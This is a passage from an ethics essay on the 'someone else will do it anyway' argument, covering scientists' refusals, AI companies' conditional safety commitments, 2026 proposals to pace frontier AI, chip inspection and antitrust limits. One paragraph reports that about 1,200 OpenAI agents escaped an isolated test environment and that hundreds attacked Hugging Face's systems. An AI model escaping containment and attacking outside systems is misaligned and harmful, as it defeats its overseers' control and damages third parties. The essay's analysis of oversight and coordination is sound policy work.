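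Some jobs do reduce these general duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Heather Douglas argues that science has no such arrangement. Often only the researchers can foresee a danger, as when the physicist Hans Bethe checked that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. Outsiders could take over this responsibility only by supervising every decision, which would take away scientists' independence. But she wants few bans, because knowledge is valuable, nobody can be sure what a project will find, and there are usually other ways to reduce the danger.

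On her account, a scientist who says "someone else will do it" cannot claim that he did not foresee the harm, so he has to show that the risk is reasonable. Pointing to a rival might help him show this if his own work made the outcome safer. Otherwise, it excuses him no more than other speeding drivers excuse a man who speeds past a school.

Professional bodies have adopted a much weaker duty. In 2005 an international panel of science academies said that scientists should refuse to do research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind", and academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Hardly any research fits that description. Koepsell points out that even ice-nine, a fictional substance that could freeze the world's oceans, would have the benefit of letting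 people skate in summer.

### What one refusal achieves

A single refusal can delay a discovery, and Thomas Douglas points out that small delays may add up because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. But they add up only if the later work has to wait, and researchers already held up by something else may never notice the delay. The carbon measurement of 1940 is the best example of a small piece of withheld knowledge that might have mattered a great deal, because German scientists needed that number and got it wrong.

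Refusing can also serve as a warning or an example, but only if people hear about it. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. Wiener published his refusal, and people still read it, but there is little sign that it slowed work on missiles or automation. Pollack probably achieved more by urging one colleague, Berg, to stop an experiment. Berg was then in a good position to ask others to pause, because he had stopped his own work first.

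A scientist who leaves a field altogether loses some chances to persuade colleagues. People who stay often say they would lose influence by refusing, and Wiener worried about this too. But Szilard, Berg and Adamala refused to do or publish particular things while remaining in their fields, and this seems to have made other scientists more willing to listen to them. The scientists in whom He Jiankui confided also had influence, since a public warning from any of them might have stopped him before he implanted the embryos.

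## Promises that depend on rivals, and rules that bind them

A public warning may stop one scientist, but stopping all of his rivals usually takes an agreement or a law. The replacement premise is a forecast of what other people will do under the present rules, so new rules can make it false. For example, if a law required companies to let every caller speak to a person, clients would have much less use for the call-centre programmer's software, whoever wrote it. He could then turn the job down without worrying that another contractor would take it.

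### What a builder has to know about rivals

An unconditional promise binds whoever makes it, regardless of what others do. A laboratory could promise not to train a larger model until it can protect its current one from theft. It can keep this promise without knowing anything about its rivals, but to judge whether the promise protects anyone, it has to estimate how likely a rival is to build the same model. If that seems likely, the laboratory will be tempted to break its promise.

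A conditional commitment binds only if named others hold back too. Those who make one don't have to stop alone, but they do have to find out what the others are doing. The commitment may also never take effect. If two laboratories each promise to hold back as long as the other does, they keep their word even if both race. In June 2026, *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, made a similar complaint, describing as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will" Anthropic's first offer to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same.

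An agreement can avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough parties have signed. In the delay model, none of the ten teams would leave alone, because each would give up the equivalent of half a year to gain only 41 days of delay. If nobody has to stop until nine teams have signed, a team loses nothing by signing while there are too few signatures, and the ninth signature brings nine years of delay. Each team therefore has a good reason to sign, though each would still rather be the one left out.

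The number of signatures required affects both how long the agreement delays the machine and how easily holdouts can block it. If the agreement started with four signatures, it would delay the machine by about eight months, and a fifth team would have no reason to join because its departure would add only 122 days. If the required number is high, a few holdouts can block the agreement. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force because it needs 44 named states to ratify it and several have not. A builder who signs such an agreement can easily find out who else has signed, but she still needs to know whether they are complying and what the outsiders can do.

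A law binds people who never agreed to it, so a builder doesn't have to trust her rivals. She only has to believe that the state, which is now responsible for monitoring them, will catch and punish those who break the law. But a law usually applies only within one country, so even if it makes the replacement premise false there, builders in other countries may still go ahead.

### Three company clauses

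AI companies have accounted for their rivals in their own rules in three ways. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests that the promise would typically apply if the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

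OpenAI promises to stop if a rival goes ahead, so this isn't a conditional commitment in the sense used here, which would require the rival to hold back too. The promise would usefully prevent a race between two careful builders, but it wouldn't apply if the rival were careless. OpenAI would also have to judge how close the rival was and whether it had good values. That would be difficult because rivals keep much of their progress secret, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to judge a rival unfavorably, since a favorable judgment could require it to give up its main business. The promise also wouldn't apply as long as OpenAI thought it was ahead.

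Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles had dropped this promise, although the old charter was still on its website in June. Altman had written earlier in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, stepping aside for a single winner, even a careful one, makes less sense than it did in 2018.

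The second clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests its models for abilities that could cause severe harm. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

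This is close to the no-difference argument written as company policy, but with stricter conditions than usual. The rival must already have released the system, and a prediction that somebody will is not enough. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. One careless release could lower standards elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 3. If every company had the same clause, none could start the decline, but one company without it could pull the others down almost to its own level. The word "meaningfully" is also a weak point, because ten companies could each add a little risk that none of them considered meaningful, much as Glover's bandits each took one bean.

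The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On paper, this promise was unconditional. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safety procedures.

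Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now relies more on published plans for improving safety and on risk reports with outside review. The policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in the version it issued in July.

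An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is mainly the competitive-loss form of the argument, but also partly the worse-builder form, since Anthropic thinks it matters that careful companies stay at the frontier. The reasoning has some merit. If five companies are level and one stops, the other four will probably reach the same ability within months, and the one that stopped will have less influence on how they handle it.

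Many outsiders nevertheless considered this a broken commitment, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. A member of Anthropic's board defended the change by saying the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison weakens the defence, because Ulysses told his crew to tie him up because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens. It was foreseeable in 2023 that competition would make a pause expensive, and a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would hold when that happened. Still, a company that expects to break a promise probably does less harm by withdrawing it openly than by letting people rely on it.

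A pause clause that applies only to a company with a lead also works badly if every company adopts it. Only a clear leader would ever have to pause, so evenly matched companies could all continue. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the pressure to cut precautions is greatest when competitors are this close. OpenAI's charter would have made it stop when it was behind, and Anthropic's policy makes a pause possible when it is ahead, but neither restrains companies in a close race.

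### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and did not promise to stop work themselves. But the letter weakens a common version of premise 3, that nobody inside the companies would support an agreement.

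The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

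The next day Dario Amodei published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and left the other two to governments and the rest of the industry.

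Amodei made the replacement argument in his essay and did not propose a halt. He wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He said a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time.

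Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed that a general slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he cited Meta's decision to hold back a model. In his view, each company can delay when it sees a danger, without an agreement. That may work for faults a company finds in its own product before release, but it does not reduce the pressure to hurry.

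President Trump also opposed slowing down. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Yet within days he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by company boards. American officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies would not break any law by missing these dates.

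Fear of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. The agreement may prevent a misunderstanding during an accident, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

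On 30 November both companies made new proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took control of the future away from humanity, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026)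 reports the two men's argument that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei asked for a law mainly because he thought a single company that did not comply could endanger the public. Regulators or licensed testers would examine the models and could block their training or release. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for work on safety. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between laboratories and includes neither an inspector nor a penalty. Amodei's plan has both, but he did not say what the thresholds should be.

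Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and decided not to use any new frontier model for capability research during the model's first 14 days. These delays are small, and Amodei calls them experiments, but they are hard to reconcile with the executive's remark in February that unilateral commitments made no sense. Apparently a company can hold back a little while its competitors carry on, though it is harder to say how much.

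| Step in 2026 | What it binds anyone to do, as of early December |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing |
| Anthropic's promise on evaluators, September | To admit them, on its word alone |
| OpenAI's matching promise, September | To carry out a first phase with four groups, under signed agreements |
| White House Accord, September | Nothing enforceable, though the companies have set dates for auditors and controls |
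| US–China incident channel, September | To slow nothing down |
| Anthropic's delays, November | Nothing, since the company can end its experiments |
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds, November | Nothing until other laboratories agree |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

Some laws already apply to AI companies, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI has published a document on how it complies with both. These laws mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks and to report serious incidents, so they do more to discourage carelessness than to slow development.

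### Whether one country can slow down alone

Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he would like Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show how much of the case for building AI depends on the premise that someone else would build it anyway.

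Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

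A slower American programme might slow China's too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy their work. Suppose copying gives Chinese laboratories six months of progress. If American laboratories kept each new model private for six months longer, the Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

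If these estimates are right, the defensive form of the argument overstates how much the leader gives up by slowing down, because it treats the rival's speed as fixed. But keeping models private delays only their release, and development continues as fast as before if the companies use them internally to build better ones. Even a 14-month lead is far shorter than the many years Lifland wants. A country may therefore be able to slow down alone for long enough to run better tests, but not to solve a problem that takes ten years.

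### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement needs a way to catch those who break it. Computer chips are probably the easiest thing to check, since they are expensive and few companies can make the best ones. Their number also limits how quickly anyone can train a model. Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach the limit, so inspectors who searched twice a year would get at least one chance to find it in use. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only 29 days, but it would be harder to hide because it would use as much electricity as a small city.

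Counting chips becomes less informative as training methods improve. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given model every year, the hidden cluster could train the forbidden model in about 145 days after one year of progress, and in about 72 days after two. Inspectors may also miss smuggled chips. Even when they find the chips, they still need to know what the owner is using them for, because the same chips can train a model or run one to answer customers' questions.

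That means looking at the training runs themselves. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to check because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The Tech Trenches blogger still believes Anthropic did delay something, because it also disclosed a delay in the documents for its sale of shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. A law written for investors can therefore make a voluntary promise easier to believe. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because an inspector would have to know what the company's researchers were doing with the model and decide whether each project was work on safety or on capability. Anthropic now makes that decision itself.

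OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Publishing this figure would give rivals a common measure, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without reaching a threshold set in perplexity. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

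Evaluators inside the companies could see more than any single figure shows. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls them good choices but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused. These terms should make it difficult to hide a serious problem entirely, but they would be less useful to a rival trying to decide this month whether OpenAI has really stopped a training run.

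Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Without penalties, an evaluator who finds a breach can do little more than announce it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gains 1 by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2 to outweigh that gain. If they catch a tenth, it must exceed 10.

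In the assurance game, inspection can help even without penalties, because it changes what each side believes. Suppose a government will hold back only if it sees at least a 50% chance that its rival is doing the same, and it currently puts that chance at 40%. Inspectors then visit the rival and find nothing. If they would have caught a cheat 80% of the time, the government should raise its estimate to about 77% and hold back. If they would have caught one only 30% of the time, the estimate rises to just 49%, which is still too low. In this example, inspectors need to catch more than a third of cheats for a clean report to change the government's decision. None of the evaluators now working in American companies can report on a Chinese laboratory.

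### When slowing down together is illegal

Even companies that trusted each other might not be legally allowed to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to limit output. Courts treat such an agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits, unless it is part of a legitimate joint project, in which case they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

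A safety motive may not help. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, much as people now fear that a race will make AI companies cut precautions. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. In another cited case, from 1990, lawyers in Washington refused new court appointments to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The Court ruled against them too, although many people sympathised with their demand.

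The law leaves companies other ways to cooperate. They can fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects such joint research. They can admit outside evaluators without any agreement with a competitor. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. A company that says competition law prevents it from cooperating on speed may be right, but that does not excuse it from acting on premise 3, and Wisor would say it has a duty to work for rules.

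Amodei has asked for government mediation or an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that a company that has already accepted a costly rule gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that heavy regulation would crush new companies. It also claims that one of METR's funders links METR to Anthropic's leadership, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

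These critics have a good point about incentives. A company that loses money by pausing alone may make money if all its competitors pause too, because none of them can then take its customers with a better product. So OpenAI's costly pause in September is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously, but not that a joint pause would be a sacrifice. Karpf (2026) also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow the race.

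Amodei's proposed law is harder to dismiss as a cartel than a private agreement would be. It would exempt smaller companies, leave states free to pass stricter rules, keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and let regulators stop Anthropic's own models. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for less supervision of itself. But the companies shouldn't choose the law's threshold, because one that sounds neutral could still fall just above what the present leaders have built.

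### Whose benefit a funder counts

In its November statement, OpenAI looks at AI from commercial, national and human points of view. Public research funders face a similar choice of viewpoint. European funders, for example, have promoted an approach called responsible research and innovation. In one influential version, the criteria include whether research is ethically acceptable and whether society would want it. It isn't clear which society that means, and a national funder will naturally think of its own.

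Judging a project by its benefit to one society makes the replacement argument stronger. Suppose a technology would bring 10 units of benefit to the country that develops it and do 30 units of harm around the world, including 3 in that country. If nobody else would develop it, going ahead would leave the world 20 units worse off, so a funder who counts everyone should refuse. But the country would gain 7 units, so a funder who counts only her own country would approve it. An ethics committee might still stop her by pointing to the harm abroad.

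Now suppose another country will develop it anyway. The world loses 20 either way, so refusing no longer helps anyone abroad, and the committee's objection is much weaker. The funder's own country gains 7 if it goes ahead and loses 3 if it refrains. To a funder who counts everyone, "someone else will" shows at most that the project makes no difference, but it gives a funder who counts only her own society a reason to pay for the work. Funders in the other country can reason the same way and cite her decision as evidence.

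Funders could avoid this by counting harm abroad as fully as harm at home, or by agreeing together not to pay for certain work. Several American funders have separately refused to fund work on mirror life. A joint refusal would be fairly easy to check, because public funders usually publish what they pay for. It would have much less effect on the largest AI models, which private companies develop mostly with their own money.
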